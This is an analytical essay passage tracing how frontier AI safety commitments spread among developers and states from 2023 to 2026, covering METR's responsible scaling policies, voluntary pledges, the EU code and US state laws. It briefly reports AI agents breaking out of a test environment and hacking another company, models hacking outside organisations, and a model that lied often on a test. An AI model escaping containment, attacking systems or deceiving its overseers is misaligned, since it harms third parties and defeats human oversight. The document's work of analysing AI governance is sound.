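Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed security campaigns on issues from landmines to nuclear abolition and produced a somewhat different list: uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. Canada's role in the landmine treaty is a clear example of such a partnership. Uncertainty also helps explain why politicians listened to Schelling and Berg.

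### A movement and an expert effort that failed

All five cases are well known because somebody obtained a limit, so they cannot show how often movements or experts succeed, just as a list of democratic transitions cannot show how often protest fails. Some failed attempts had most of the same advantages.

The American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple, only two governments had to agree, and fear of nuclear war was widespread. In June 1982 up to a million people rallied in New York. Knopf credits the movement with getting the Reagan administration to start negotiating earlier than it had intended, but neither government adopted the freeze. In Europe, millions demonstrated against new NATO missiles, but the first arrived on schedule in 1983.

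Experts failed to limit the use of the atomic bomb in 1945. That June, a committee of scientists working on the bomb, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the American government to consider alternatives to dropping it on Japan, but the government dropped it two months later. Their report had suggested that the bomb might come to be treated like poison gas, which armies had left unused because the public would disapprove.

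After the war many of the scientists organised, lobbied politicians and tried to win public support for international control of atomic energy. According to the sociologist David Meyer, the first wave of public concern lasted only a few years, until fear of the Soviet Union outgrew fear of nuclear war. United Nations talks on international control also failed. The atomic scientists had as much prestige and inside knowledge as Berg's committee in 1974, but they were asking rival governments to give up control of their most powerful weapon, whereas Berg asked colleagues to accept a delay.

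## How did safety commitments spread among AI developers, and have they held?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have made safety promises that no law required. Like the biologists at Asilomar, they proposed limits on their own work and understood it better than the officials who might have regulated it. But many of the biologists depended on one public funder that could hold them to those limits, whereas AI developers depend on investors and customers and are racing one another.

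### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The commitments were to last until laws on the same subjects took effect.

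The White House convened the signers and issued the three-page text. It is not publicly known how much of the wording came from the companies. The first version suited them in one respect, since it covered only models more powerful than any already released, which exempted their existing products.

A company that refused to sign faced no penalty. Apple stayed out for a year with no visible consequences. The administration promised "decisive action" on AI, and an executive order in October 2023 made some reporting compulsory, but those rules applied to developers whether or not they had signed.

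### METR's proposal and the first policies

A more demanding idea came in 2023 from METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle with the developer's current safeguards. The developer would test for those abilities as its models improved. If a model had them, the developer would stop making its models more capable until the safeguards were ready. Policies of this kind are now usually called frontier safety policies.

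METR gave the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Before releasing it, the developer would have to make sure that users could not get that help and that terrorists could not steal the weights. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would also avoid developing more models with the same ability.

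The proposal made a pause in AI development depend on test results, which was meant to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. An escape clause allowed a developer to continue if rivals pressed ahead and created unacceptable risks, provided it had tried everything else and openly told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and saw them as practice for regulation.

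Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post appeared. The policy defined four "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous, according to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?* METR had already been consulting several parties, so the dates do not show that Anthropic had the idea first. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with framing its proposal, and he also helped design Anthropic's policy, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

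OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No government had yet required such a policy or formally agreed one with them, although British ministers had already shown interest in the idea.

### The pledge at Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The frameworks would set thresholds for severe risks and explain how the companies would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

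The two governments convened the signers and announced the text. Its central ideas were already in METR's proposal and the three existing policies, but there is no public record of who wrote which parts. Four more companies joined later.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, all of them among the twenty that had made the pledge. Nine of the twelve published theirs after the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did so in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. Gallagher describes xAI's first version as mostly placeholders, and the company did not publish a fuller one until August.

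By METR's count, the other eight had not published a comparable policy. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral and Inflection among them and notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices. These companies had broken a public promise to governments but faced no formal penalty, and companies that never signed had even less to fear.

### What the companies copied

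METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve policies.

| Element | What the company sets out | Policies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Accountability | Who will check that it follows the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights | How it will prevent theft | 11 |
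| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test a model | 9 |
| Halting deployment | When it will stop a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full testing of abilities | How it will avoid underestimating a model | 7 |

Companies copied the general form of safety policies more readily than the promises that could stop their work. All twelve companies described how they would update their policies, but four set no conditions for halting development. Eleven policies include protecting model weights from skilled thieves, which is expensive, so cost does not fully explain which commitments companies adopted, although companies also have their own reasons to stop competitors from stealing their models.

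Some details of the policies are very similar. Anthropic set one of its weapons thresholds at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's equivalent concerned "novices" with basic relevant training, and Microsoft's included people with an education in science or engineering. The policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, though only six of the twelve included the last.

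A few companies adopted the policy format for different purposes. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, included child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code in its framework. These harms are serious but are not the catastrophes METR had in mind. Counting twelve policies therefore overstates how far companies agreed on METR's norm, much as counting the countries that allowed dual citizenship would have given a misleading picture of Russia.

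### Chinese companies

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax, joined the Seoul commitments, but none is among METR's twelve. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed their own AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body created under government guidance, brought them together. METR cites an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how these commitments mirror the Seoul ones.

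The resemblance suggests that the norm spread to China, and Zhipu's signing at Seoul may have been one way it did. It does not show why the companies signed. Companies in China need regulators' approval to offer many generative AI services to the public, so they may find it hard to refuse an invitation from a body close to the state. It is not publicly known whether refusing would have had consequences for them, or how the companies and officials divided the drafting.

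### The White House accord of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked outside organisations. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Trump convened the meeting, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials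 had helped shape the wording.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of the one-page accord. Companies promise to monitor their models, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promise to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee at each company oversee the process. None of the layers includes the central idea of METR's proposal, a level of danger at which a company must stop.

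Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting, but neither company signed, although both had signed earlier commitments in 2023 and at Seoul. The accord has no penalty for companies that do not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the companies have not agreed on a single testing method.

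The original text also had no timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the signers agreed on some dates. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. It is too early to judge whether they will meet these dates.

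### Why did the companies sign?

Persuasion by experts best explains where the idea of a frontier safety policy came from. METR's staff and advisers agreed on what the danger was, how to test for it and which policy they preferred, which makes them a good example of what Haas called an epistemic community. Their influence may have begun before they proposed that policy, because some companies had already promised the White House that they would test whether models could replicate themselves, a danger METR was studying.

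METR may not have had to change anyone's mind. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and they belonged to the same small research community as METR. This looks like what Checkel called simple learning, in which people adopt a new means to an aim they already have. Showing that METR persuaded the leaders of other companies would require interviews and private minutes like those Checkel used in Europe, but no comparable record is public.

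Imitation helps explain why the policies look alike, but Galton's objection applies, because companies that seem to copy one another may all be copying METR, the Seoul text or advice from their trade association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and it has published guidance on how to write and carry out such policies. The later companies could not have been following evidence of success, since nobody yet knew whether a policy had prevented any serious harm. xAI's placeholders suggest that it wanted to be seen to have a policy before it had decided what the policy should be.

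The timing most strongly suggests that companies publishing safety policies after the Seoul summit did so because governments invited them to. Three policies existed before the summit's pledge, and several more appeared around its deadline. Experts and a few companies had already developed the idea. Governments gave it a public ceremony and a date, and brought it to companies that might otherwise have ignored it. The timing does not show that governments chose what the policies contained.

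Fear of regulation probably made the invitations harder to refuse. The companies that signed in July 2023 knew that the White House was considering further action, and METR presented its policies as a way to prepare for laws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found company support for the voluntary approach, which could reflect either a preference for it over legislation or a sincere belief that laws would move too slowly. No company has said in a public document that it signed to prevent a law.

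The 2026 accord is a harder case because its signers had little reason to fear regulation by this administration. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes mounting calls to regulate AI and a White House that preferred self-policing. The signers might still have feared Congress, the states or a later president, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its terms will become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as Washington's response to the recent safety failures.

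Public reputation is the explanation with the least direct evidence. A company may hope that a safety policy will reassure customers, officials or the researchers it wants to hire. But no study has shown that lacking a policy lost companies business or staff, and Microsoft and Amazon evidently decided they could leave the White House without signing. Reputation probably matters more to some companies than others. Anthropic had presented itself as unusually careful, so it had more to gain from being first and would also lose more by retreating.

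Developers also faced pressure from campaigners, who in October 2023 were calling for a pause in AI development. That month, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger offered the new policies as a better alternative in *RSPs are pauses done right*, and wrote that they "could very much live or die" on public support. This is evidence that at least one insider thought public opinion mattered, but not that campaigners caused any company to adopt a policy. Some people who shared the campaigners' fears disliked the idea. *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum index compiled by elifland (2023), lists a critique titled "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

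### Did companies keep their promises of 2023?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signers on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the eight commitments. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights.

A company received a point only if its own published documents showed that it had met the indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 judgements, and the whole team discussed the rest.

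The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged less than 45.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen received no points. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, but the individual company scores they report imply 17. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

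A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because most of them did not require it to publish evidence and it may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are also weak evidence that a company kept its commitments. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models received the points automatically. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

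The study also cannot show what the promises changed. Every company reported on what its models could do, but companies advertise that anyway. The early signers may have scored well because they were already doing more, as Wang and colleagues suspect, or because they were large enough to publish more documents. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), a summary of journalists' findings, similarly concluded that companies had made progress on testing and labelling, but that it was unclear how much of this came from the commitments.

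A better test would compare how the signers' conduct changed after July 2023 with how it changed at similar companies that did not sign. But so many leading American developers signed that few suitable comparisons remain. Wang and colleagues recommend a more practical improvement for future pledges: each company should report after six months on what it has done and whether it would have done it anyway.

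### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The promise to pause development was the part of a frontier safety policy most likely to cost a company money. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if a model crossed a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it published version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. The news outlet Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and on risk reports.

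Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* magazine that the company could not make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The reasoning is that if Anthropic paused and others did not, dangerous models would still appear, and a more careful company would have less influence over them.

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, gave a less obvious reason. He wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force the company to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make safety tests less trustworthy when a company runs them itself.

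That is a weakness in the original policy, but Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Kaplan's reason would still have applied, because honest verdicts from outsiders would have made a pause more likely while rivals carried on.

METR's 2023 escape clause covered a similar situation. A company could continue only after trying other remedies, and it had to admit that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's concern about rivals was therefore part of the norm from the beginning, but Anthropic changed its policy before anyone had declared an emergency.

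The episode resembles the commitment problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote, in which the poor cannot rely on the elite's promises of future redistribution. People who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause were in a similar position, because the company could rewrite its policy whenever the promise became burdensome. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

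Other companies kept their policies but disputed what the policies required. Gallagher collected several cases for the Midas Project, a watchdog that is critical of the industry:

- In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent. It said that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.
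- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cyber ability. Critics said that its policy therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods.
- That same month Google released an improved version of its "Deep Think" system and relied on the published safety evaluation of an earlier model. It later said that it had carried out additional tests.

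These examples come from a critic, and the companies contested them. But in each dispute the company's own interpretation stood, because no outside body had the authority to settle the matter before the model's release. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as the next chapter explains. Gallagher objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to satisfy California's law, so its more detailed promises remained voluntary.

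A company may also pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026. A company that drops its promise may therefore still pause, though outsiders have less reason to expect it to.

### Drift or deliberate choice?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies may be lowering their standards without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalised deviance to explain how the space shuttle *Challenger* could be lost in 1986 without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until managers launched in freezing weather and the seals failed.

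Barkett and colleagues identify four causes that they also find in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Pressure to produce makes caution look like an obstacle, so people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous. People mistake past success for proof of safety. Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them. Regulators become too dependent on the companies they oversee.

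Barkett and colleagues see four problems in AI development. Companies compete to release models, treat an uneventful release as evidence that their tests work, and separate safety researchers from the executives who decide on releases. Companies also write the policies that are supposed to restrain them. The researchers compare this last problem with the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the company's own regulator.

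The paper describes its contribution as conceptual rather than empirical, and acknowledges that companies that were learning would also revise their safety policies. Its historical cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often the same pressures end harmlessly. Treisman faced the same difficulty when he studied only the rulers who had lost power.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies' revisions to their safety policies reflect learning or deviance becoming normal. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become clearer or stronger. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events and make the policies more permissive. Researchers could test this with the policy versions companies have already published, but Barkett and colleagues have not yet done so.

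By that standard, Anthropic's revision gives some support to normalised deviance, because Kaplan explained it by the behaviour of competitors. But Anthropic removed a written promise and explained why, which looks more like a deliberate response to competition than the drift Vaughan described, in which engineers did not realise that their standards had slipped. Karnofsky's account also suggests some learning, since he believed that experience had revealed a fault in the policy. The disputes at OpenAI, Google and xAI may be better places to look for drift, because each company departed from the apparent meaning of a rule while maintaining that it had complied.

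### When a promise needs a penalty

If competition undermines these promises, the remedy depends on how developers compete. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model of an AI race in which two developers compete for a large prize. Each can follow safety precautions or skip them, which saves money and time but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

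To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth 100, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster. The model measures gains per unit of time, so a faster win makes the prize worth 150. The example leaves out the cost of precautions and the small income earned along the way.

| | Rival is careful | Rival skips precautions |
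|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Developer skips precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

The figures are the developer's expected gains. Two careful developers share the prize and get 50 each. If only one skips precautions, it wins 150 half the time, or 75 on average, and the careful one gets nothing. If both skip them, each can expect 37.5. Each developer therefore expects to gain more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, yet both would gain more if both were careful than if neither were.

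At this speed, individual and shared interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. If the risk is higher, developers become careful without any agreement. If it is lower, the faster, riskier race is better for the developers overall in the model.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful. The promise took effect only if both made it. If one broke it, its partner or an outside institution could punish it by slowing it down, though a partner that did so was left somewhat worse off itself. Developers that had made no promise could take risks without being punished. They simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategy was doing best.

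When punishment hurt the offender much more than the punisher, promises greatly reduced risky behaviour in the range where such behaviour was a problem. The best strategy in much of that range was to promise, keep the promise if the other side made it too, punish anyone who broke it, and skip precautions when facing anyone who refused to promise. When punishment was less efficient, some developers made promises they did not intend to keep. Punishment by an outside institution also produced better results when the penalties were larger.

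In this model, a developer that refuses to promise gains little, because its rivals stop being careful too. Anthropic's original promise to pause, by contrast, applied regardless of what its competitors did. Its new policy takes account of rivals and is closer to the successful strategy in that respect. But the strategy also requires punishing rivals that break their word, and Anthropic has no means of doing that.

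The model assumes that developers can tell when someone has broken a promise, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's computers. It also counts only the developers' gains and losses. A real AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the race, so the range in which risk-taking is better for everyone would be smaller than the model implies, and might not exist.

Public promises of the kind made since 2023 are fragile. Companies that failed to publish the policy they had promised at Seoul lost no ground to their competitors. Under the 2026 accord, an outside auditor may make broken promises easier to detect, but the company hires the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. The milestones announced in December set dates for these checks but no penalty for a company that fails them.

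## How did AI safety commitments spread among states?

Governments can penalise AI companies that break their safety promises, but only if they accept that overseeing those companies is their job. At the start of 2023, hardly any government had a policy on severe risks from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that people can no longer control. By the end of 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws on such risks, while the president of the United States opposed anything that might slow the technology.

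### The summits and the safety institutes

In late May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A week later hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In early June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park that November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and develop policies to address them. The declaration created no legal duties, so governments gave up very little by signing.

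Experts and companies warned about the risks of AI, and officials decided how to respond. Checkel would expect social learning here, because ministers had few settled views and heard about the subject in private from people they respected. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and Sunak also wanted Britain to be known as a centre of AI policy. Most of the other signers had no leading AI company to oversee, so emulation more likely explains why they signed.

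Britain also turned a government taskforce into the first AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed by the end of 2024. An international network of these bodies first met in San Francisco that November. Other governments began to copy the British institute when it was only a few months old, before it had a record of success. This too suggests emulation, although governments that want to test the same few models have a practical reason to share methods.

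Governments then moved away from the word "safety". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, describes how later summits turned to sovereignty, investment and adoption. France called the Paris meeting of February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement. India called its meeting a year later the AI Impact Summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name.

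The institutes' work changed less than their names. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but his administration kept CAISI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then considered a compulsory review of such models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. Meanwhile CAISI agreed to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI. Government testing therefore continued under a hostile administration, but it still depended on the companies' consent.

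### The European code

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, the draft had no rules for models like those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added some in 2023. National governments were reluctant, and France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves. The Act became law in 2024 and requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

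The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies must show this in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing the code therefore had a drawback that refusing the companies' public pledge at Seoul in 2024 did not.

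The code's main requirements closely resemble what companies were already promising. Signers must write a safety framework, define levels of risk, test their models and protect the model weights. CSIS cites a comparison by Oxford researchers that found extensive agreement between the code and the companies' published policies. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents and covers some dangers that most companies had left out, such as large-scale manipulation.

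The drafters struggled most with outside evaluation. Companies argued that requiring it went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group working on technical safeguards, said that companies should not "grade their own homework". In the final version, a company needs an outside evaluator unless its model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find a qualified one.

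In Europe, officials created the legal duty first, and experts then based its details on what companies had said they could do. This is a limited form of learning, because the company policies showed which rules companies would accept but had no record yet of preventing harm.

### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were.

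Bengio campaigned for the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made some of them, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security".

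Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, supported more transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect employees who warn of dangers. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation.

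SB 53 has no shutdown rule, no checks on customers and no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but later removed it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law that summer and later endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following the European code or a federal testing agreement.

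Officials consulted experts after a policy had failed, as Checkel's account of learning would predict. But learning cannot fully explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. He had criticised the first bill for its narrow scope, yet the one he signed, SB 53, was narrower still. Its main duties apply only to developers that have revenue of at least $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A better explanation is that SB 53 placed a lighter burden on companies and so met weaker opposition.

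The EU applies its strictest rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three models above the Californian threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the European one. Developers often keep their training figures private, so the count probably understates how many models SB 53 covers. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 even though none of its models was among the three.

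SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause promise in 2026.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. An early version required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but neither provision is in the final law. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the evaluations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

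Some details match exactly. California's legislators lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50 and added loss of control to the list of risks. New York later made both changes, as did Illinois in SB 315, which became law in 2026. New York also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. Like the Venezuelan tax law that referred to Mexico's constitution, these details are good evidence that one government copied another.

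The states' reasons for copying are less clear. Hochul presented her law as a common standard with California, and legislators from several states had worked together. Companies also prefer one set of rules to many. Competition may have played a part if New York feared that stricter rules would drive business away. A bill that had already survived lobbying and been signed by a governor was also an obvious model.

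Illinois went further than California by keeping outside evaluation. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, says the first annual audits there will take place in 2028. The table compares the five texts.

| | Status | Who has duties | Outside evaluation | Time allowed to report an incident | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Published July 2025 | Developers that sign | Required, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Yes |
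| SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers, computing providers and auditors | Required | 72 hours | Yes |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers | Optional | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Developers | Optional | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Developers and outside evaluators | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes |

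CSIS describes European and American state rules as a case of "coevolution", and doubts that the states simply imported Europe's rules, because many of the same people worked on several texts at once. After SB 1047 failed, Bengio went to work on the European code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report for Newsom. The same few companies lobbied everywhere, and many of the same campaign groups took part. These laws are therefore not independent decisions, so Galton's objection applies to them too.

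Companies and experts worked out the common core of these laws, and legislators then took it up and decided how much to add. Campaign groups sponsored both Californian bills, but there is little sign that voters in general acted first. The failure of SB 1047 suggests that company practice set a rough limit on what could pass in 2024. The audits in Illinois suggest that the limit has since moved.

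### Resistance from Washington

Trump has resisted regulation from above. In September 2026, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. He gives preserving the American lead as his reason.

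His administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override some state laws. The chapter on diffusion described these tools of coercion, but here a government is using them to keep a norm from spreading.

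Federal pressure may have stopped or weakened AI laws in two states. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The bill's author was a Republican, so party loyalty does not explain the opposition. In May, Colorado replaced a broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Either state might have acted the same way without federal pressure, and New York and Illinois passed their laws despite it.

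Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override state laws in the past year was a statute. Congress had dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. A June 2026 House draft would have overridden those laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against it. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

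That bill began to change after Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll combined the two subjects, so it is weak evidence of demand for AI safety rules. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes. Trump could also veto the revised bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

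On 18 November, California published recommendations for legislation beyond SB 53, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

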